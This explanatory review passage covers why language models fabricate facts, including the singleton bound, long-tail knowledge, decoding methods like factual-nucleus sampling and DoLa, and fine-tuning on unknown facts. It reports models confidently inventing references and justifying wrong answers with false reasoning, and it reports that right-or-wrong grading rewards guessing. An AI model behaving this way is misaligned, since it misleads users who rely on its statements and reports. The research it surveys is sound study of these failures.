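Models seem better at keeping fiction separate from fact when the fiction is familiar. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open models prompts that presented 100 untrue statements as true, then asked about real facts. Some prompts used familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, the cartoon home of SpongeBob. Others used names the researchers had generated, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." With the generated statements in the prompt, models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Familiar fiction generally had less effect. The study tested statements in the prompt, and training on the same statements might work differently.

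Models are also better at recognising fiction when asked than at acting on that knowledge. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models answered multiple-choice questions about concepts that other models had invented. When one version of the test added the option that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist, models chose it much less often than they identified the concepts as fictional when asked directly. A model writing a biography is not asked whether each name it produces is real, so a score like 0.992 is an upper limit on how well it will separate fact from fiction in its own text.

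### How story-generation researchers see the risk

Researchers who build story generators tend to treat factual errors as a minor concern. The 2022 paper on Re3, a system that writes stories of over 2,000 words, acknowledges that language models can produce untruthful text and argues that a focus on creative stories limits the potential for abuse. The argument is reasonable as long as readers know they are reading a story.

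Re3 records details about each character, such as their occupation or relatives, then checks new passages against that record and tries to correct any contradictions. A check like this could catch the contradictory description of the unicorns' horns in GPT-2's story, but it would miss a wrong date for a real battle if the story used the same date throughout.

Other systems leave the checking to people. In the STORIUM study, players of the game edited passages that a model suggested, and the study measured how much of the model's text they kept. Dramatron, DeepMind's tool for drafting plays and screenplays, also relies on a writer to revise its output. Writers may cut a false claim about a real person if they notice it, but they have little reason to check every date when they are editing to improve the plot.

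## Why models guess at rarely mentioned facts

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to fabrication even when every training document is true. They illustrate the reason with a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard trained on many such sentences can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But the training text isn't enough to determine what most people had for lunch, so a model that predicts well has to spread probability over every plausible lunch. If it writes new sentences of this kind, most of them will be false.

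Kalai and three colleagues generalised the argument in 2025, in the paper where they also criticise right-or-wrong grading. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Writing valid text and recognising it

Their proof starts from the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. A language model gives every text a probability, so it can serve as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the text's probability is high enough. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

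To make this precise, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. Training produces a second distribution, $\hat p$, and the model's error rate is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to errors:

$$err = \hat p(E)$$

The classification test draws half of its texts from $p$ and picks the other half at random from $E$. The model accepts a text $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $err_{iiv}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of the test that it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

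$$err \ge 2\,err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The factor of 2 comes from looking at both ways the classifier can fail. When the classifier accepts a false text, that text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model must have assigned it a probability above $1/|E|$. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier can also reject valid texts because the model gives them low probabilities. If the rejected texts make up 30% of the training distribution, they add 15 points to $err_{iiv}$. About 30% of a calibrated model's output also consists of texts with such low probabilities. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output in this range, since there are only $|V|$ of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small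 when there are many more possible errors than valid texts.

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration at the threshold. If $T$ is the set of texts that the model accepts, then

$$\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|.$$

For example, if the accepted texts make up 60% of the training distribution but 70% of the model's output, $\delta$ is 0.1. Pretraining tends to remove such a gap because it minimises a loss, and the model could reduce that loss by lowering the probabilities of all the accepted texts by the same small factor and raising the others to compensate. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so $\delta$ is zero when the loss is at a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this one adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small $\delta$.

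This is a weak form of calibration, because even a useless model that gave every text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero.

A single birthday illustrates the inequality. Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone its training text never mentions, and that it always names a date. There are 364 wrong dates, and with nothing to go on it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so $err_{iiv}$ is 0.5. With $\delta = 0$, the model's error rate must be at least

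$$2 \times 0.5 - \frac{1}{364} \approx 99.7\%.$$

The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

Classification can be hard for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues report that in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before replying, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but no model can work out a birthday that appears in no document and follows no pattern.

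### The singleton bound

Kalai and colleagues call facts like these arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the other facts predicts them. How often a base model has to guess at them depends on how many are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate them. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the record. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%.

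The singleton rate, $sr$, is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once in the training text. Suppose a corpus has 100 statements of birthdays, where 80 are about Einstein and the other 20 are each about a different person. The singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The next birthday statement has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new.

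For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability,

$$err \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The 2 reflects the two valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with $N$ allows for chance, since the singleton rate of a sample can differ from the true share of unseen facts.

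If 20% of the examples are singletons, each question has 364 wrong dates and the model is perfectly calibrated, the results are:

| Training examples | $2/\lvert E\rvert$ | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | none |

A smaller corpus weakens the bound without reducing errors, and below about 330,000 examples the bound gives no information.

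With 100 million examples, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks random dates for the others, and they prove an upper limit on its error rate, about 20% in this example. The model answers correctly about the singletons, the people whose birthdays appeared exactly once. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw, and the number of singletons only indicates how common such people are.

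Collecting more text may not lower the singleton rate much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how large the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

### Tests with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A rate this far below the singleton rate is consistent with the bound because the models also became less calibrated.

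The exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide and did not check its numbers strictly. The datasets also differed in how many different facts they contained, as well as in their singleton rates. If every fact in 10,000 records appears at least twice, there are at most 5,000 different facts to learn, which makes the task easier.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned four small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%.

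The theory also implies that a less calibrated model can make fewer errors. To test this, Miao and Kearns made models overconfident by repeating some of the training biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of them ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Miao and Kearns suggest that the model shifted probability from guesses to facts it had learned well. Its accuracy at completing specific facts stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have continued to improve it.

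Repeating facts works better as a test of the theory than as a remedy. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. A model may also produce the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### Rare facts in real training text

Real models also make mistakes about many facts that appear in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around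 10,000.

These counts overstate how often the documents contain the answer. When the researchers read 300 of them, only a third had enough information to answer the question. So ten relevant documents probably include only three or four with enough information.

Questions about rarely mentioned facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who answered similar questions with the background text in front of them did best on the rare ones. To test whether training on relevant documents improves accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. Both versions did badly on questions that had only a few.

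More web text of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because facts that were rare in one corpus were rare in the others too. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. Training has improved a great deal since 2022, and the best current models do well on AA-Omniscience. Their results do not test the estimate directly, because the questions are different and the models' sizes are not public.

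### How many facts a model can store

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, although the singleton bound gives little reason to expect this. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most papers appear on many web pages, and few should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the models themselves, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

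One possible limit is storage capacity. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) reported that a model with 160 million parameters could memorise 7 million facts with 80% accuracy. Later work measures capacity in bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used a different method and estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

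At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In experiments with invented biographies, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) calculates that each person's details take up about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. By that measure, the model could store details of roughly 290 million people:

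$$\frac{14 \times 10^9}{47.6} \approx 2.9 \times 10^8$$

A model also has to use the same capacity to store grammar, other languages, computer code and much else. Facts also need repetition before a model can store them reliably. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A fact that appears on one web page gets far less repetition than that in ordinary pretraining.

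Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. A program looked up nearly 9,000 references and scored how well their details matched real papers, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted the formula

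$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit gave $\alpha = 1.48$ and $\beta = 0.46$. Making a model ten times larger therefore improves its references as much as multiplying the literature on the topic by about $10^{1.48/0.46}$, or 1,600.

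Model size and topic rarity together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout, which has 32. The score also drops for wrong details and irrelevant papers, so 0.43 does not mean that 57% of the references were invented. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout.

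The smallest models reused the same titles and surnames. When asked about political science, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Larger models correctly cited less well-known papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

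The study is correlational, and the number of scholarly works is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in training text. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checking program. The other four handled the comparison with human reviewers, who agreed with the program 94.4% of the time. In every disagreement, the program had failed to confirm a real paper, so it may have scored the models slightly too low.

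### Assumptions behind the bound

The singleton bound applies only where there are many plausible wrong answers. If a question has ten plausible wrong answers, $2/|E|$ is 0.2, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. The occupation of Samuel Witwer's father is a borderline case, because some occupations are much more common than others, so a guess has a fair chance of being right.

The original 2024 bound also depends on unseen facts being about equally likely. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the claim that its error rate is close to the share of unseen facts. If some unseen statements can be much more probable than others, the original bound gives no information once the training set is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements. Patterns in the facts can also reduce errors. Kalai and Vempala point out that a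 model can learn what someone has for lunch if that person eats the same thing every day.

The 2025 proof also makes the simplifying assumption that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several. Kalai and Vempala avoided the problem by defining calibration over facts instead of wordings, but calibration is then hard to measure, because a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of every possible wording. Counting singletons in a real corpus is also difficult, because a program would have to recognise that "born on 14 March 1879" and "turned 50 on 14 March 1929" give the same birthday. Nobody seems to have counted them in a full web corpus, so the 20% in the example above is only an illustration.

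The proof also covers long texts if any text with at least one false statement counts as an error. If a biography contains five arbitrary facts, each with an independent 18% chance of being wrong, about 63% of such biographies contain an error. A cautious writer would leave out a birth date they didn't know, but a base model leaves it out about as often as similar biographies in its training text do, and the people who wrote those biographies usually knew the date.

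The proof also assumes that people ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the proportions differ, but the rate could be lower if users mostly ask about famous people.

### Errors about facts the model knows

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they have learned the relevant fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with descriptions that fit two similar scientists, followed by a detail that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because so much text links him with relativity.

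When models had to answer with only a name, their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Random guessing between the two scientists would be wrong half the time. In many cases when a model answered wrongly, it gave the right answer when the researchers asked about the deciding fact separately, so it had the knowledge but did not use it.

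Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are very frequent in the training text. In their mathematical model, they assume that the details in the prompt do not change the balance between the two candidates, so the more frequent association is almost certain to be chosen. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. The experiments suggest that storing more facts would not remove every error, and this may also apply to mix-ups such as naming the wrong novelist for *The Best of Me*.

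### Is fabrication inevitable?

Fabrication is not inevitable, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would never state anything false. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. The bound does not rule this out, because such a system is not calibrated to ordinary text and so has a large $\delta$. The bound applies to base models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated.

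Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text would not solve the problem by itself. The proof already allows for training text that contains them. A calibrated model learns how often people give such replies to each kind of question, not which answers it lacks. If people answer 90% of birthday questions with a date, the model will also give a date about 90% of the time, even for people whose birthdays are missing from its training text.

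Some researchers call hallucination inevitable. In a 2024 paper, Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued this by proving that no language model can learn to answer every computable question correctly. Kalai and colleagues accept, in OpenAI's summary of their paper, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but they argue that a model can decline those questions. The two groups disagree largely about whether abstaining counts as a failure.

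However, a model that avoids all errors may have to leave out much of what it could validly say. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2024 in an abstract setting where a "language" is any set of valid strings. A learner is given a list of languages, sees examples from one of them without being told which, and has to produce new strings from that language. They proved that the learner can eventually stop making errors, but it may do so by using only a small part of the language, much as a biographer could avoid mistakes by writing only about a few famous people.

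According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2025 study by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues and a related line of work show that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that a learner allowed to keep making errors at a limited rate can generate more collections of languages each time that limit is raised, although some collections remain impossible at any error rate. These results describe the long run, as a learner sees more and more examples, so they do not give a minimum error rate for a chatbot, which can be useful without covering every true statement.

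## How random sampling and early mistakes add errors

A model can give the right answer the highest probability and still write a wrong one, because the software usually draws each token at random. Lee and colleagues point out that "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if a single draw produces "1962" instead.

### From probabilities to a token

Suppose a model has written "Barack Obama was born in" and, to keep the example small, only five tokens can follow. The first column of figures gives invented probabilities, and the others show how often three common rules would pick each year:

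| Year | Model's probability | Greedy choice | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 60% | 100% | 86% | 65% |
| 1962 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 22% |
| 1960 | 12% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 1963 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 1959 | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

Greedy choice always takes the most likely token. Temperature, written $\tau$, makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The model first computes a score $z_i$ for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

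$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling, which favours the most likely token. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$. Here the first three years reach 92%, so the software drops the other two and divides the three remaining probabilities by 0.92. The model never writes 1959, but it still gets the year wrong 35% of the time, only slightly better than the 40% from sampling all five.

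Greedy choice gives the right year in this example only because the model assigns that year the highest probability. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) likewise argues that low temperatures make answers more repeatable but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned or learned wrongly.

### Why software samples at all

Greedy decoding tends to get stuck in a loop, as in the sentences about the San Francisco bridge. About 16% of greedy continuations from Lee and colleagues' largest model ended in repetition, compared with 0.1% under nucleus sampling. For their smallest model, the figure for greedy decoding was 59%.

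Writers of fiction also want a prompt to produce more than one story, which requires some randomness. In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 on WritingPrompts and generated stories with $p$ set anywhere from 0 (greedy) to 1 (no restriction). Five people rated each of 100 stories per setting. A $p$ of 0.7 did best on average for coherence, fluency and relevance to the prompt, while 0.9 did best for interest. Ratings fell more clearly outside that range. The raters agreed only slightly, so the best value is uncertain. They also did not rate accuracy, which matters little in a story, so a $p$ that suits fiction may be a poor choice for a biography.

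### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise that rests on the same idea as their sentence-completion loss, that errors tend to come late in a sentence. Their rule, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers $p$ as the sentence proceeds. For the $t$-th token of a sentence,

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ decays and $\omega$ is a floor. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the values run

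0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53, 0.48, 0.43, 0.39, 0.35, 0.31.

The twelfth would be 0.28, so the floor of 0.30 takes over until the sentence ends. Then $p$ returns to 0.90.

If every word is one token, the year in "Barack Obama was born in 1961" comes sixth, where $p_t$ is 0.53. "1961" has a probability of 60%, so it is the only candidate left, and the model always gets the year right. But if the sentence begins "In 1961", the year comes second, where $p_t$ is 0.81. Three years then remain as candidates, and the error rate is 35% again. The software also treats a full stop as the end of a sentence, so an abbreviation such as "Dr." would presumably reset $p$ just before a name.

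Lee and colleagues tested each part of the rule on their model with 1.3 billion parameters, here with true openings:

| Rule | Named-entity error | Diversity | Continuations ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Greedy choice | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Decay only | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
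| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

With the lower floor, the full method keeps about four fifths of the advantage in named-entity error that greedy decoding has, but avoids most of its repetition. At the same diversity, the method also has a lower error than ordinary nucleus sampling with a smaller $p$, so the timing of the randomness matters as well as the amount.

The diversity scores make greedy choice look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues measured diversity across ten continuations of each prompt, and greedy choice presumably produced the same continuation ten times, which would limit its score to about 0.1. But its error scores may be too favorable, because text that repeats itself introduces few new names that could be wrong.

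Factual-nucleus sampling also adds to the benefit of better training. In the 530-billion-parameter model trained with topic prefixes and the sentence-completion loss, it cut the named-entity error from 18.3% to 14.5% but also halved diversity to 0.33.

### DoLa

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", changes the model's token probabilities before a sampling rule is applied. A language model processes text in a stack of layers (32 in Meta's LLaMA-7B), and normally only the last layer's output determines the next token. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) also converted the output of earlier layers into token probabilities. They noticed that predictions of names and dates often kept changing in the last few layers, while predictions of words like "was" settled much earlier. They took this as a sign that late layers add factual knowledge.

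For each token, DoLa works as follows:

1. It finds the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's.
2. It discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
3. It divides each remaining token's final probability by its probability in the earlier layer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. Suppose the probability of Seattle rises from 45% in the earlier layer to 50% in the final one, while that of Olympia rises from 5% to 40%. Greedy decoding would pick "Seattle", which has the higher final probability. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1.1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, which become 12% and 88% when rescaled to sum to 100%, so DoLa picks "Olympia".

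In four LLaMA models, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points. Part of the gain came from the models answering more often. The 33-billion-parameter model's share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but it declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 38%, so its combined score rose.

DoLa has not transferred well to other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models in *Steering off Course* and found that its gains on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA were mostly limited to the first LLaMA and Pythia, another early open model. They also found that the original multiple-choice scores were calculated without the final rescaling. Correcting this lowered one of LLaMA-7B's scores from 0.64 to 0.52, still well above the 0.41 without DoLa. On the same measure, DoLa lowered Qwen 2 72B's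 score from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers started to become more probable at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one did little to separate them.

*PruneCD* (2025) found a related problem in Llama 3.1 8B. DoLa often picked a very early layer, whose probabilities had an average entropy (a measure of how spread out they are) of 11.75. If that figure uses natural logarithms, it is almost the maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the probabilities were nearly equal and dividing by them barely changed the ranking of the tokens. *PruneCD* instead compares the model with a copy of itself that lacks some layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tries other ways to choose the layer.

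### Sampling in current models

Random sampling probably causes a smaller share of the errors in today's assistants than it did in the base models of 2022. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ picks the same token as greedy decoding whenever one token has a probability of at least 90%, and post-trained models often assign one token that much probability, whether or not it is correct.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, collected wrong answers to which post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had given an average token probability of at least 95%. When they asked the same questions ten more times with a temperature of 0.7 and $p = 0.9$, the model kept producing the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. This is partly because they selected very probable answers, which usually recur, but it means that changing the sampling settings would not have corrected most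 of these errors. They also tried five remedies that leave the model unchanged, including DoLa. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors without losing over 3% of the correct answers.

Studies of temperature support the same conclusion, although they tested questions about supplied text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero was the most accurate in 60% of them. A given model's scores at its best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 points, while the best and worst models differed by over 70. In *MemoReason* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 changed the accuracy of OLMo-3, a small open model, from 69.7% to 69.4% on questions about real things.

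For open-ended text, the best evidence comes from GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues generated all their biographies with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and 5% to 10% of the claims were still unsupported. No study seems to have counted false claims in long texts by the newest models at several temperatures.

Many deployers can no longer adjust these settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores any temperature or nucleus setting in a request. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests with non-default values, according to LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to different models. The developers still choose a sampling rule, but users cannot replace it with factual-nucleus sampling. DoLa needs access to the model's inner layers,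 so outsiders can use it only on models they run themselves.

### False openings

An early error can lead to more errors under greedy choice as well as under random sampling. In Lee and colleagues' tests, false openings raised the largest model's named-entity error by about 7 percentage points under both greedy choice and nucleus sampling, where it rose from 33.3% to 40.5%. A model learns from documents whose later sentences usually fit the earlier ones, so after a false opening it is more likely to write a false sentence that fits.

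Given the opening "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", the model, using greedy decoding, continued with sentences recommending too much red meat, then too much sugar, fat and processed food. The named-entity error doesn't count these sentences because they contain no names, so false openings may do more harm than the 7-point gap indicates. The extra training with topic prefixes and the sentence-completion loss reduced the gap to about 3 points.

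### Defending a wrong answer

A model can also generate the false opening itself. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each question was about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. In more than 95% of replies, the models answered "Yes" or "No" first and explained afterwards.

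When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. Asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as wrong when the researchers presented them in a new conversation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The justifications presented were all false, so a tendency to answer "no" could have raised both figures.

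Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the model giving its answer before its justification. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to test whether a large number is prime, so its first word is close to a guess. If it wrongly answers "No", the text that fits best is a factorisation, which doesn't exist for a prime number. Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 produced error rates about as high as greedy decoding did.

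In biographies, however, an early mistake had little effect on later accuracy. Zhao and colleagues changed the facts in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue from there. The share of supported claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and across everything after the first sentence it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is probably because most facts in a biography, such as an actor's films, do not depend on the birth date, whereas a false claim that a number is not prime can only be justified by more falsehoods.

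### Errors later in a text

Longer biographies contain a higher share of unsupported claims, but the length of the preceding text does not seem to be the cause. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early or personal life, then 200 words about their career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed roughly 100 words or more than 400.

Accuracy depended on how much the model had to write on one topic. The researchers compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Splitting the text between two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points. A user who wants a more reliable text can therefore ask for less detail on each topic, even if the whole text stays long.

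Position may matter more in other kinds of writing. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors in summaries of long documents concentrate near the end, though these are errors of faithfulness to the source. In long generated stories, *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that models typically established a fact 15% to 30% of the way through and contradicted it later. The study treated the earlier statement as correct, so every contradiction had to come later. Still, the long gaps between the two statements for dates and places suggest that models lose track of such details.

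### Reasoning before answering

If the error occurs because the model commits to an answer in its first word, having it work out the answer first should help. Adding "Let's think step by step" to Zhang and colleagues' questions removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for prime numbers and 30% or less for flights. A mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes.

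Developers have since built this step into their models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users cannot turn off the model's thinking. But reasoning helps less when an answer depends on a fact the model doesn't have. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that answer directly. On six tests of long answers, both reasoning models fabricated more. QwQ-32B's factual precision averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its counterpart, though its answers were more detailed. DeepSeek-R1 gave less detail than its counterpart and still made more errors.

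Results for later models are mixed. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on descriptions of simulated worlds. Thinking reduced the model's error rate on what the description stated from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its error rate on what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. The study suggests that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to invent intermediate events.

The most encouraging figures for open-ended answers come from OpenAI's 2025 chart of ChatGPT traffic. The thinking version of GPT-5 made less than half as many errors per claim as the non-thinking version. Both could search the web, so the thinking version may have done better partly by searching more effectively.

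## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change fabrication

Post-training can raise or lower fabrication, depending on which examples developers use and which responses they reward. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, fabricated more than similar models without reasoning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* suggests that such training concentrates on mathematics and code and neglects factual accuracy.

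### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a base model on answers written by people or other models, and some of these answers contain facts the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such examples on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. Their questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?", came from Wikidata entries.

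To find out which answers the model already knew, they put each question to it in ten different prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 random samples each time. If all 170 answers were wrong, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of examples and tested them on other questions. The copies answered every test question, so lower accuracy meant more false answers:

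| Facts in the training examples | Accuracy when training stopped at its best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ones the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference, but with longer training they reduced the model's accuracy. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly under greedy decoding, the accuracy of the copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also dropped on types of question that were not in the training set, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

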